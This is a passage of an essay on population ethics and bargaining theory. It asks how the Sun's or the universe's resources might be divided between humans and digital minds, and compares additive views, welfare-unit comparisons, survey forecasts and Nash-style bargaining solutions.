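*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves more general results about when value becomes linear. It divides the universe into lives that our choice affects and a background population that exists whatever we do. An additive view, such as the total view, gives each life its own value and adds these up. The paper shows that many non-additive views rank our options as an additive view would, provided the background population is large enough.

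Average welfare is the simplest example. Adding *n* minds with welfare *w* to a background of *Z* individuals whose average welfare is *c* raises the overall average by

*n*(*w* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*).

If *Z* is much larger than *n*, the denominator hardly changes, and the gain is proportional to *n*. The average view then agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is *c*. Variable-value views, which multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises towards a ceiling, also agree with it when the background population is large enough. But Tarsney and Thomas can't say in general how large it must be, because the function could stay almost linear up to any population size.

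Tarsney and Thomas find an exception in a view that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and lowers the weight on each person's welfare by a constant percentage at each step. This view does not become additive however large the background is, because the weights never level out, much as in the halving example. It also implies that adding one excellent life can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate, a consequence they call crazy.

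In an earlier version of the paper, *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) imagine ten billion present people with a welfare of 1. We can either raise their welfare to 1.5 or ensure that 10^17 future people with a welfare of 2 come to exist. The table shows the ratio of the second option's value to the first's on the average view if background welfare averages zero.

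| Background population | Value of the future people, relative to the present improvement |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 10^13 | 4,000 |
| 10^20 | 39.96 million |
| Result if value is exactly linear | 40 million |

The average view is close to linear only when the background population is larger than the population at stake. Past life on Earth is too small a background here. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the last 500 million years, but the Sun could run about 2 × 10^25 digital minds at once. If those vertebrates were the entire background, with an average welfare of zero, giving humans half of the Sun would lower average welfare by about 0.003%.

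Whether value is linear on this view therefore depends on life elsewhere. Astronomers have found no curvature in the observable universe, which implies that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach. If civilisations arise independently throughout it, at least 99% of them should be beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this than in their figures for animals, because nobody has found any life beyond Earth.

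Life elsewhere would also set the critical level. If most of it consists of small animals that die young, average welfare is probably near or slightly below zero, and adding almost any happy digital mind would be an improvement. If most of it belongs to advanced civilisations, the average could be very high or very low. With a high enough average, digital minds with merely good lives would make the universe worse, so keeping resources from them would be a benefit.

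#### Ignoring everything we can't affect

Someone could avoid these conclusions by counting only lives in our causal future. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world better in favour of making one region of it better. It also leads people with identical values to work against each other. In their example (names added), Ann and Ben each care about average welfare in their own future. Ann must choose between creating a person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben chooses, and one with welfare −1, who will live after Ben chooses. Ben then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

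If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, so the average from Ann's point of view is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates three people at 5 to raise the average, which is then 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 from Ann's point of view and 5 from Ben's.

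### Bounding only the difference we make

We can keep the ceiling relevant more directly by applying it to the difference we make, whatever exists elsewhere. If the ceiling is low enough that a common-sense utopia around one star achieves most of the possible value, digital minds could do nearly as well with one star as with 10^22. Humans could then have almost everything else with little loss to digital minds.

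Such a view makes people averse to risk in their own contribution. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that this can lead them to choose a worse prospect for the world. If we do nothing, a fair coin toss determines whether the world's value is 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). One option adds 10 either way, which makes the total 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, which makes it 10 or 21. The second option is better for the world because both offer an even chance of 10, but its other outcome is 21 instead of 20. Someone who values the square root of the difference they make will still choose the first, because they prefer adding a certain 10 to an even chance of adding 0 or 21.

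Groups that reason this way can also defeat their shared aims. Suppose two donors each choose between saving slightly fewer than two lives for certain and a 50% chance of saving four, and exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. If both gamble, together they are certain to save four lives. If both take the safe option because each wants to be sure of making a difference, they save slightly fewer than four. Humans and digital minds could make the same mistake with galaxies if each group separately bounded the value of its own contribution.

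*Better difference-making views* considers two repairs. The first is to sort each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them. This would remove the problem with the coin, because it would no longer matter which result went with heads. The second is to stop treating inaction as the standard of comparison. But most views that do this make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available, and they could favour long shots even more strongly than risk neutrality does.

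Another difficulty is how to combine good and bad. Forethought considers adding up the good and the bad separately, applying a ceiling to the good and a matching floor to the bad, and then combining the results. Suppose that one star's worth of good gets more than halfway to the ceiling. One star's worth of suffering then gets more than halfway to the floor, so even a civilisation that filled 10^22 stars would lose over half of its possible value if it contained one star's worth of suffering. A human share of 0.01% would contain 10^18 stars. On this view, the loss from giving humans this share would depend almost entirely on whether they allowed even one star's worth of suffering in it, and hardly at all on the resources digital minds gave up.

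The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. A little suffering then barely reduces the value of a vast good future. But a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, would be as good as extinction, and adding a utopia around one star would make the whole nearly as good as possible. Forethought adds that if there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one. Someone who adopted this view to leave more room for humans might then have to conclude that extinction would be better than taking the risk.

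## Comparing units of welfare between humans and digital minds

A common unit of welfare is needed to compare what humans gain from their share with what digital minds lose by giving it up. Doubling a digital mind's resources might benefit it more or less than doubling a human's would, because the mind might live through a thousand years in one calendar year, feel far more intensely than people do, or feel almost nothing.

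We couldn't learn from the mind's choices which of these is true. Suppose that a woman's welfare is log2(*x*), where *x* is her resources. She is indifferent between having 2 units for certain and tossing a coin for 1 or 4, because 2 units give her a welfare of 1, and the coin toss gives her 0 or 2, which average 1. A digital mind with a welfare of 1,000 log2(*x*) + 5 is indifferent too, since 2 units give it 1,005, which is the average of 5 and 2,005. Choices therefore determine a utility function except for its scale and zero point. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the same is true between people. Utility functions alone can't show whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

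A famous argument for adding up welfare doesn't supply the missing unit either. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proved that overall value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold. Greaves explains these conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*: the ranking of gambles for each individual must follow expected utility theory, the overall ranking must follow it too, and a gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody must be better overall. A sum that counts digital utility a thousand times as heavily as human utility meets these conditions as well as an equally weighted one. Greaves defends Harsanyi against critics who deny that utility derived from gambles measures welfare, but accepts that the theorem leaves the weights open.

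The weights can also reflect moral status. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-patient" if its interests count for more than equally strong human interests, perhaps because it has greater psychological capacities. Some philosophers deny that such beings are possible, because they think humans already have full moral status. In a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether a mind gains ten times as much welfare as a human from a doubling of resources, or gains the same amount of welfare but has it counted ten times as much.

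### How the weights divide the endowment

Suppose that everyone's welfare is logarithmic and that a doubling of resources adds *w* units to it, where *w* may differ between individuals. An individual who gets a fraction *s* of the endowment then has a welfare of *w* log2(*s*) plus a constant. A little more of the endowment adds welfare at a rate of 1.44 *w*/*s*. Total welfare is highest when this rate is the same for everyone, since otherwise we could raise the total by moving resources to whoever has the higher rate. Each individual's fraction must therefore be proportional to their weight:

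*s* = *w* / (sum of all the weights).

The constants drop out, so the position of the zero point doesn't matter as long as the population is fixed and everyone gets enough to live on.

With equal weights and 10,000 digital minds for every human (82 trillion for 8.2 billion people), every individual of either kind gets the same amount, so humans together get one part in 10,001, or just under 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom's split therefore maximises total welfare under these assumptions. The table shows what happens if a doubling of resources benefits a digital mind more or less than it benefits a human.

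| Value of a digital mind's doubling, in human doublings | Human share of the Sun | Fraction of the possible human gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 47% |
| 1 million | 0.00000001% | 25% |

A thousandfold change in the unit of welfare can remove about ten doublings from each person's share. The number of digital minds matters just as much. If they used the Sun's entire output at 20 watts each, there would be about 2 × 10^15 of them per human. Dividing that output equally among humans and digital minds would leave each human with about 20 watts, a fifth of what a human body needs from food.

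If digital welfare is linear, humans do much worse. Let *x* be each human's resources as a multiple of today's average, and let *d* be the welfare that digital minds get from one such unit, measured in human doublings. Giving a human slightly more adds 1.44/*x* per unit and costs digital minds *d*, so the best amount is

*x* = 1.44/*d*.

The size of the endowment, *R*, doesn't appear in the formula, so each human gets a fixed amount regardless of *R*. The human share, *x*/*R*, therefore approaches zero as *R* grows.

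For example, suppose a 20-watt digital mind has a life as good as the average human life today, which is 8.7 doublings above zero by Jones's figures. The 2,300 watts that a person uses now could run 115 of these minds, so *d* is about 1,000 and *x* is 0.0014, or 3 watts. Nobody can live on that, so total welfare is highest when humans get nothing. The formula would give humans 0.01% of the Sun only if a digital mind's life were worth about six trillionths of a human doubling. Even then, humans would get no more from 10^22 Sun-like stars than from one.

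### Comparing how intense experiences are

The most natural way to set the unit of welfare is to compare what minds feel. *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (Fischer and Sebo, 2023) describes a doctor who must choose between treating a man in agony from a severed artery and a man with a papercut. Other things being equal, the doctor should treat the first man, and can judge this without a theory of utility. The doctor would face the same question if the patient with the severed artery were a virtual human who might really be suffering.

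Digital minds might have experiences beyond anything a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a larger mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience, even if no pleasure can be more intense than one that takes up a mind's whole attention. The Arb Research commentator is sceptical, and suggests in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that one of the best accounts of what makes one mind's pleasure more intense than another's implies that the most intense pleasures are equal in all conscious minds.

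The best case for comparing intensity seems to come from a reader's reply to the commentator. Two identical brains presumably feel the same thing in the same circumstances. If one of them then loses some of the neurons that dampen pain, it probably feels the same injury more intensely. Engineers could make a series of such changes to a digital copy of a human brain, creating a mind that we would have good reason to think feels more intensely than we do.

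However, the reader doubts that there is any fact about *how much* more intense the pain becomes, and dividing an endowment requires that number. The comparison also fails if some changes raise intensity and others lower it, as would surely happen in going from a human brain to a mind that engineers designed from scratch.

Behaviour could provide a rougher scale. Pain might count as severe if the sufferer can't turn their attention away from it, and as extreme if it drives them to reckless acts. But this scale only ranks experiences, and a very simple mind whose pain was either fully on or fully off might reach the top of it whenever it felt pain.

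#### Smallest noticeable differences

One way to measure welfare is to count the smallest differences in happiness that a mind can notice. Ng uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness to defend comparisons between people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If each increment counts as one unit, someone who can distinguish 200 levels of happiness between misery and bliss has twice the range of someone who can distinguish 100. An advantage of this method is that experimenters could test how finely a person or a digital mind distinguishes its own states.

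Counting steps seems reasonable between humans because their brains are alike, but it is less convincing for minds that people design. An engineer might double the number of levels a mind can distinguish without making its best state any better or its worst state any worse, and the mind would then count for twice as much. Some of the experts in Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) raise a similar doubt, suggesting that greater processing power might let a mind distinguish more finely between similar states without proportionally increasing its capacity for welfare.

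### Giving everyone equal influence

We could give everybody's preferences equal influence, which wouldn't require looking inside their minds. Equal range, also called the zero-one rule, scores each individual's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Equal variance scales each individual's utilities to have the same spread around their own average. Either method keeps a mind with enormously strong preferences from dominating everybody else, and MacAskill and colleagues mention this as a possible fairness reason for using one.

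Equal range can still distribute influence badly because it depends only on each voter's best and worst options. For example, one voter might think that half of all options are fine and half are terrible, while another finds almost all options about equally good, apart from one wonderful option and one dreadful one. Under equal range, the first voter has a full unit at stake in many ordinary choices, while the second almost never has more than a tiny fraction of a unit at stake.

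MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer equal variance. Someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence on the result, so they propose measuring influence by how far a set of utilities is from complete indifference. With the usual geometric measure of distance, the result is proportional to the standard deviation. Equal variance also follows from a version of voting power that considers how much voters gain from getting their way as well as how often they do. (The paper mainly applies these arguments to disagreements between moral theories.)

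To see how the choice affects the endowment, suppose that human welfare is logarithmic, digital welfare is linear, and there are again 10,000 digital minds per human. The options are all the divisions of the Sun that leave humans with at least today's resources. If humans get a share *f*, equal range gives each human a score of ln(*fR*)/ln *R* and each digital mind a score of almost exactly 1 − *f*. The total per human is

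ln(*fR*)/ln *R* + 10,000(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* = 1/(10,000 ln *R*). For the Sun, ln *R* is 30.6, so humans get about 0.0003%.

With equal variance, the best *f* is the standard deviation of 1 − *f* across the options, divided by 10,000 times the standard deviation of ln *f*. Both standard deviations depend on how much weight each option gets. If all percentages get equal weight, the standard deviations are 0.29 and 1, and humans get 0.003%. If all powers of ten get equal weight, the standard deviations are 0.12 and 8.8, and humans get 0.00014%.

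| How the unit is set | Human share of the Sun | Resources per person, as a multiple of today's | Fraction of the possible human gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-watt digital life equals an average human life today | None | None | None |
| Equal variance, all powers of ten count equally | 0.00014% | 28 million | 56% |
| Equal range | 0.0003% | 65 million | 59% |
| Equal variance, all percentages count equally | 0.003% | 580 million | 66% |

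The three calculations that equalise influence give people between 56% and 66% of their possible gain. These figures are close because twentyfold differences in the share are small on a logarithmic scale. Comparing the quality of lives leaves people with nothing, so the choice between these two approaches matters far more to humans than the choice between range and variance.

Equal influence also keeps the human share from collapsing as the endowment grows. Under equal range, humans would still get 0.00012% of 10^22 Sun-like stars. But this is because a larger endowment raises the best outcome a digital mind could have, so everything it might gain from one star counts for about 10^22 times less. That is troubling, because a digital mind's pain should not matter less when there turn out to be more stars.

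MacAskill and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fixing one scale for all the decisions that somebody might face. They show that setting the scale separately for each decision can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. But using a single scale requires knowing where each option stands among all possible options, which they admit is often very hard.

Shulman and Bostrom make three objections to such methods. The methods could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. They would ignore emotions, which people ordinarily use to judge how strongly somebody wants something. They would also give powerful groups with good alternatives no more than weak ones, so the powerful groups might refuse to cooperate.

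The reader who replied to the Arb Research commentator notes that one mind's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as its greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times. No scale could then match both minds' best, worst and neutral states at once. A company could also double its influence by running two copies of a mind. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on these methods with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, says that the search for a clearly principled method in a sense failed. It adds that people can manipulate any reasonable method by lying about their preferences, and those who can design a mind's preferences could do so without lying.

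### Estimating capacity from proxies

Researchers who compare animals use a more empirical method, estimating each species' welfare range (the distance between the worst and best states it can experience) from observable features. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, notes that cognitive, emotional, social, behavioural and neurological differences between animals may all affect their capacity for welfare.

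To illustrate such estimates, Fischer and Sebo suppose that an elephant's welfare can vary from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it could be has a welfare of −0.09, and an ant that is 50% as badly off as it could be has a welfare of −0.0045. The elephant is worse off, even though the ant is much closer to its own minimum. If both species' welfare were logarithmic in resources, and doubling an animal's resources helped it in proportion to its welfare range, an elephant should get 100 times as many resources as an ant.

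Using proxies takes account of evidence that assuming equal range leaves out, and it avoids giving a thermostat the same weight as a person. But the result depends on which proxy one chooses. If processing power is the right proxy, a digital mind that does a thousand times as many operations per second as a human brain should count a thousand times as much. In the logarithmic example, humans would then get 0.00001% of the endowment. If the right proxy is having emotions like ours, the same digital mind might count for much less than a person.

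Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, argues that even when we compare animals, the same data can support several conclusions about their welfare. If one animal reacts more strongly than another, it may feel more, or it may just show the same feeling more clearly. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they assume that the animals are similar in some relevant way.

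Fischer and Sebo point out that those assumptions could fail for digital minds, which share no evolutionary history with humans and may also work differently. They are still cautiously optimistic, because researchers once doubted that they could compare welfare between people, and later between species, but then found methods good enough for some purposes. Unlike ants, digital minds might also be able to describe their experiences, although this helps only if people have good reason to believe them.

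A firefighter who can save either an elephant or an ant only needs to guess which would suffer more, but someone dividing an endowment has to put a number on the difference. If they average several guesses, the result depends on whether they measure welfare in human or digital units. Suppose a digital mind's doubling is equally likely to be worth one human doubling or 1,000. The average is 500.5, which gives humans 0.00002% in the logarithmic example. If we measure in digital doublings instead, a human doubling is worth either 1 or 0.001, an average of about 0.5, and humans get 0.005%, which is 250 times as much. It seems more natural to hold the human unit fixed, since most of the doubt is about digital minds, but doing so gives humans the smaller share.

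### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only systems whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly as large as a human's.

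In one question, respondents estimated how quickly the combined welfare capacity of digital minds would grow after the first one was created. They were told to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, although their median estimate of the chance of any digital mind by then was 40%. The table gives their answers, and its last column adds the share of resources that humans would get if all welfare were logarithmic in resources and doubling a mind's resources helped it in proportion to its capacity.

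| Combined capacity of digital minds | Median years to reach it | Mean years | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 | Almost 100% |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 | 99.99% |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 | 89% |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 | 0.8% |

The medians count an answer of "never" as 10,000 years, and the means leave it out. The means are much longer because a few people expected growth to take centuries or more. By the median forecast, the human share would fall below 1% within a decade. Reducing it to 0.01% would take digital minds with the combined capacity of 82 trillion humans, 82 times the largest amount in the survey.

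Only the total capacity affects this calculation, so it makes no difference whether a data centre contains one enormous mind or a million small ones. Equal range and equal variance, by contrast, would require a rule for counting digital minds, and Caviola and Saad could not find a suitable one.

The forecasts are weak evidence about what will happen. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, and several respondents said their answers to this question were especially speculative. A large capacity for welfare could also mean much suffering. About 20% of those who answered a separate question expected the total welfare of digital minds to be negative ten years after the first was created.

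Most respondents doubted that individual super-beneficiaries would matter much in the first decade. The survey asked what proportion of digital welfare would then belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was zero. Some thought such minds would contribute either almost nothing or almost everything. Others questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything.

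### If there is no common unit

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can compare two people's satisfactions, because introspection shows each of us only our own mind. This argument is probably too strong, since taken literally it would also mean that a doctor cannot judge a severed artery to be worse for one patient than a papercut is for another.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks that Robbins was right for the wrong reasons. He argues against the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, whatever one feels. If we know only how two people rank their options, we can match their best and worst options but can't compare anything in between. If we also know the relative strengths of each person's preferences, he argues, the only way to compare them is equal range, which gives everyone the same maximum and minimum.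 Since he considers equal range unfair, he concludes that welfare can't consist in satisfying preferences.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub rejects the argument that equal range is the only method of comparing welfare, and MacAskill and colleagues cite equal variance as a counterexample. Weintraub also objects that if unfair comparisons were enough to refute a theory of welfare, other plausible theories would fail too. Hausman's argument therefore gives little support to scepticism about every kind of comparison. Comparisons of feelings, for example, could survive it.

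Fischer and Sebo's deeper reason for doubt is that human and digital experiences might be of entirely different types, in which case there might be no fact about which is more intense. Some philosophers similarly argue that we can judge a life only by the standards of its own kind, so one elephant's life can be better than another elephant's but not better than an ant's. Fischer and Sebo think the research is worth doing even if it will probably fail, because so many lives could depend on it.

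If no common unit of welfare exists, nobody can say which division of resources maximises the total. It would also make no sense to call the 13 doublings that humans give up small compared with what digital minds could do with the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom's two estimates would still make sense, because each compares outcomes for one group on that group's own scale. Humans and digital minds could also still bargain, since each side only has to judge offers by its own standards.

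## Dividing the endowment by bargaining

Suppose that humans and digital minds negotiate over the Sun's output as two parties, each judging offers by its own welfare, which is logarithmic in resources for humans and linear for digital minds. If they can't agree, humans stay at today's level and the digital side gets nothing, as would happen if humans declined to build any digital minds. Under the two best-known theories of bargaining, humans would get about 3.5% or 8% of the Sun's output, which is hundreds of times the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom suggest.

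### Two theories of a fair bargain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who are perfectly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He asks how much each should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He measures gains from the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if bargaining fails, and sets three conditions for the agreement:

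- No other available agreement is better for both people.
- If they would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that contains it.
- If their positions are mirror images of each other, they gain equally.

Utilities have no natural scale, so the answer also can't depend on the units used for either person's utility. Nash proves that the only rule satisfying all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains.

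In his example, Bill and Jack swap possessions without using money. The best trade under the rule is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Jack also gave Bill his hat, the gains would be 14 and 3. The sum would still be 17, but the product would fall to 42. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by a thousand would multiply both products by a thousand, so the first trade would still be best. If both people instead value money linearly and can pay each other, the rule splits the profit equally.

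The second condition is the controversial one, because it makes options that nobody chooses irrelevant. Someone who gives up a very attractive option might reasonably expect something in return. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces this condition with another: if one side could now get more at every level of utility the other might demand, it must not end up with less than before. The paper's four axioms also leave a single rule, under which both sides get the same percentage of the most they could have gained. For humans, this is the percentage of the possible gain that earlier sections calculated.

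### A logarithmic side against a linear side

Let *x* be the resources humans get and *x*0 what they have today. Humans gain ln(*x*/*x*0) and the digital side gains *R* − *x*, where all resources are in multiples of present human use, so *x*0 is 1. Nash's rule maximises

ln(*x*/*x*0) × (*R* − *x*).

Giving humans slightly more raises the first factor at a rate of 1/*x* and lowers the second at a rate of 1. The product stops rising when

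*x* ln(*x*/*x*0) = *R* − *x*.

Dividing both sides by *x* and rearranging gives the human share:

*f* = *x*/*R* = 1 / (1 + ln(*x*/*x*0)).

For the Sun, the solution is an *x* of about 7 × 10^11. Its natural logarithm is 27.3, so humans get 1/28.3, or 3.5%.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule requires ln(*x*/*x*0)/ln(*R*/*x*0) to equal (*R* − *x*)/*R*. For the Sun, both fractions are 92% when humans get 8%. (The digital side could at most gain *R* − 1, but the difference is negligible.)

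| Endowment and division | Human share | Fraction of the possible human gain | Fraction of the possible digital gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun, Shulman and Bostrom's split | 0.01% | 70% | 99.99% |
| The Sun, Nash | 3.5% | 89% | 96% |
| The Sun, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 8% | 92% | 92% |
| 10^22 Sun-like stars, Nash | 1.3% | 95% | 99% |
| 10^22 Sun-like stars, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4% | 96% | 96% |

Humans get less than half because they have little use for the last part of a large share. If they had half the Sun, another percentage point would raise their gain by less than 0.1% and cut the digital side's gain by 2%. If they had only 0.01%, doubling their share would raise their gain by about 3% and cut the digital side's gain by only 0.01%. Nash's rule picks the split at which a small transfer would raise one side's gain by the same percentage as it cuts the other's.

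A larger endowment lowers the human share only slightly, so the amount humans receive grows almost in proportion to the endowment. Maximising summed welfare would instead give them a fixed amount or nothing.

The shape of the human welfare curve matters more than the size of the endowment. With η at 0.9, Nash's rule gives humans 9.6% of the Sun. With η at 1.26, it gives them 0.06%, although that small share delivers 99.8% of their possible gain. If human welfare were linear too, they would get half. This illustrates the standard result that the more cautious of two bargainers does worse. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the result highly fragile, because it can fail when one bargainer is more risk-averse than the other at almost every level but not at all of them. The logarithm is more curved than a straight line everywhere, so the exception doesn't apply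 here. It could apply if human welfare rose steeply at some threshold, for example if a certain amount of energy made a much better kind of life possible.

Treating all digital minds as one party also helps humans a great deal. If 10,000 digital minds per human each bargained separately, and the agreement maximised the product of everybody's gains, humans would get about 0.0005% of the Sun, which would give them 60% of their possible gain.

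### What happens if the talks fail

What humans get in this model depends mostly on the assumed disagreement point. The next table applies Nash's rule to the Sun again. In the rows that mention death, a human life today is 8.7 doublings better than death, the figure based on the value of a statistical life.

| If there is no agreement | Human share |
|---|---|
| Humans keep 1% of the Sun, digital side gets nothing | 24% |
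| Either side is equally likely to take everything, and humans stay at today's level if they lose | 3.8% |
| Humans stay at today's level, digital side gets nothing | 3.5% |
| Humans die, digital side gets nothing | 2.9% |
| Humans stay at today's level, digital side gets half | 1.8% |
| Humans stay at today's level, digital side gets 90% | 0.4% |
| Humans stay at today's level, digital side gets 99.8% | 0.01% |

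The prospect of death reduces the humans' share surprisingly little, because the 8.7 doublings are small compared with the 39 they gain from the agreement. The amount the digital side could get on its own matters far more. In effect, the digital side keeps that amount, and the two sides bargain over the rest.

Shulman and Bostrom don't derive their split from bargaining theory. The last row shows that bargaining would produce it only if the digital side could get about 99.8% of the Sun without human consent. A 0.01% share is a very poor bargain for humans if they negotiate before they build digital minds, or while they can still switch them off, but it may be the best they can expect if they wait until digital minds control almost everything.

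This sensitivity to power is also the main moral objection to dividing the endowment by bargaining. Nobody's needs change between the first row and the last, yet the human share falls by a factor of more than 2,000. Shulman and Bostrom say that setting weights by bargaining power comes "perilously close" to "might makes right". They add that it gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what they can offer in return.

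Digital minds that don't exist yet can't negotiate, so an early agreement would be among humans, some of whom would speak for those minds. The digital side would have only as much bargaining power as these representatives had.

### Why abundance might discourage conflict

The engineer Eric Drexler uses a simpler model in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* to argue that the prospect of vast resources should make rivals less eager to fight over them. Two parties with logarithmic utility divide a total. If the total is fixed, one party can gain only if the other loses. If it grows a thousandfold, both can gain enormously, and the exact division matters much less to each.

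Suppose each party starts with half. After the expansion, half of the new total is 1,000 times what a party had originally, or 10.0 doublings, and 90% is 1,800 times what it had, or 10.8 doublings. If a party that fights and loses ends up with only its original resources, fighting for 90% is better than accepting half only if its chance of winning is above 92%. If the total had grown by only 50%, a chance above 41% would have been enough.

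Expansion doesn't change the extra 0.8 of a doubling, but it increases what a party risks by fighting for it. The argument therefore works only if a fight could destroy or forfeit the peaceful share. It wouldn't deter a party that could take more without risking what it already had.

It also works much less well for parties with linear utility. After a thousandfold expansion, such a party would fight for 90% if its chance of winning were above 56%, and further growth would hardly change that threshold.

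Drexler himself doubts that people value doublings equally across such a wide range. In a footnote, he says he thinks most people with $100,000 a year for personal consumption would care far more about going to $200,000 than about going from $100 million to $200 million, though both doublings add the same logarithmic utility. He concludes that the value people place on an outcome depends on the position from which they view it, and that his argument works only if decision-makers face one big choice about a transformed future instead of a series of small ones.

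One possible explanation for the footnote is that welfare flattens out faster than a logarithm. That would strengthen Drexler's conclusion, because the difference between 50% and 90% would be even smaller. Another is that people judge gains relative to what they have at the time. In that case, someone who already has $100 million might want the next doubling as much as anyone wants a doubling today. Two parties could then agree on an equal split beforehand and be tempted to fight over it once they were rich.

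### What each side can gain from trade

The parties can still trade after they divide the endowment. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts the largest gains when one view is easy to satisfy, for example because it values our own solar system far more than distant galaxies. Forethought therefore recommends making sure that such views get the little they need.

A party with logarithmic utility and one with linear utility can also trade across possible futures. Suppose there is an even chance that the endowment turns out to be just the Sun or 10^22 Sun-like stars, and that humans are due 0.01% of it either way. Humans could offer half of their stars in the large future in return for half of the Sun in the small one. They would lose one doubling of their resources in the large future and gain 12.3 doublings in the small one. The digital side would lose half a Sun in the small future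 and gain 5 × 10^17 Suns in the large one. Both sides would be far better off in expectation, although digital minds alive in the small future might bitterly regret the deal.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses deals of this kind between individuals. In its example, Beth wants to be sure of a decent amount, and Bill values space resources more linearly. Beth pays Bill if governments distribute space for private ownership by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they don't. The two have to agree before anybody knows what will happen. Courts might not enforce the deal, because in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. People might also misjudge what they are giving up, so the essay suggests capping the fraction that anyone can stake, perhaps at 10%.

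Linear parties with different aims have less to offer each other. Each wants as much as possible of the same resources, so an exchange only helps if some use of those resources serves both aims. In one of Forethought's examples, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom build a society whose members have both. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that even if such a society achieved 99.999% of what each group wanted, trade would only double the value each could get from its own half. A hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values.

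Being similar doesn't necessarily help. Two people who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, may have less to trade than either has with an environmentalist. How much a linear party ends up with therefore depends mainly on how much it starts with. (The shared goods discussed earlier are an exception.)

#### The date of the bargain

People with a weak linear preference may look easy to satisfy now but become much harder to satisfy later. Forethought points out that in a Nash bargain held today, they might get most of what they want by securing the goods with quickly diminishing returns. Once they have those goods, only their linear preference is left to bargain over.

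The effect can be very large. In the earlier case, humans have ordinary logarithmic preferences and also get a trillionth of a doubling from each unit of a second good. If they bargain from today's level, Nash's rule still gives them 3.5% of the Sun, because with that share they would spend nothing on the second good. If they instead already own 7% of the Sun, the point at which they start to want the second good, and nobody owns the rest, both sides value the remaining 93% linearly and the rule splits it equally. Humans then end up with about 53%, even though their preferences are the same.

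The side with linear utility should therefore want an early agreement, while humans are still poor. Humans might do better by waiting, but only if their bargaining position didn't weaken in the meantime.

### Threats

Nash assumes in *The Bargaining Problem* that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which rules out threats. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) defines a solution for general two-person games, which he derives both from axioms and from a model of how the players negotiate.

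In the simpler model, a credible threat increases a side's share by making the other side's disagreement point worse, even if nobody carries it out. If digital minds could credibly threaten humans with something 100 doublings worse than life today, the human share of the Sun would fall from 3.5% to 1%. If humans could threaten the digital side with as much suffering as the whole Sun could produce in happiness, the human share would rise to about 7%.

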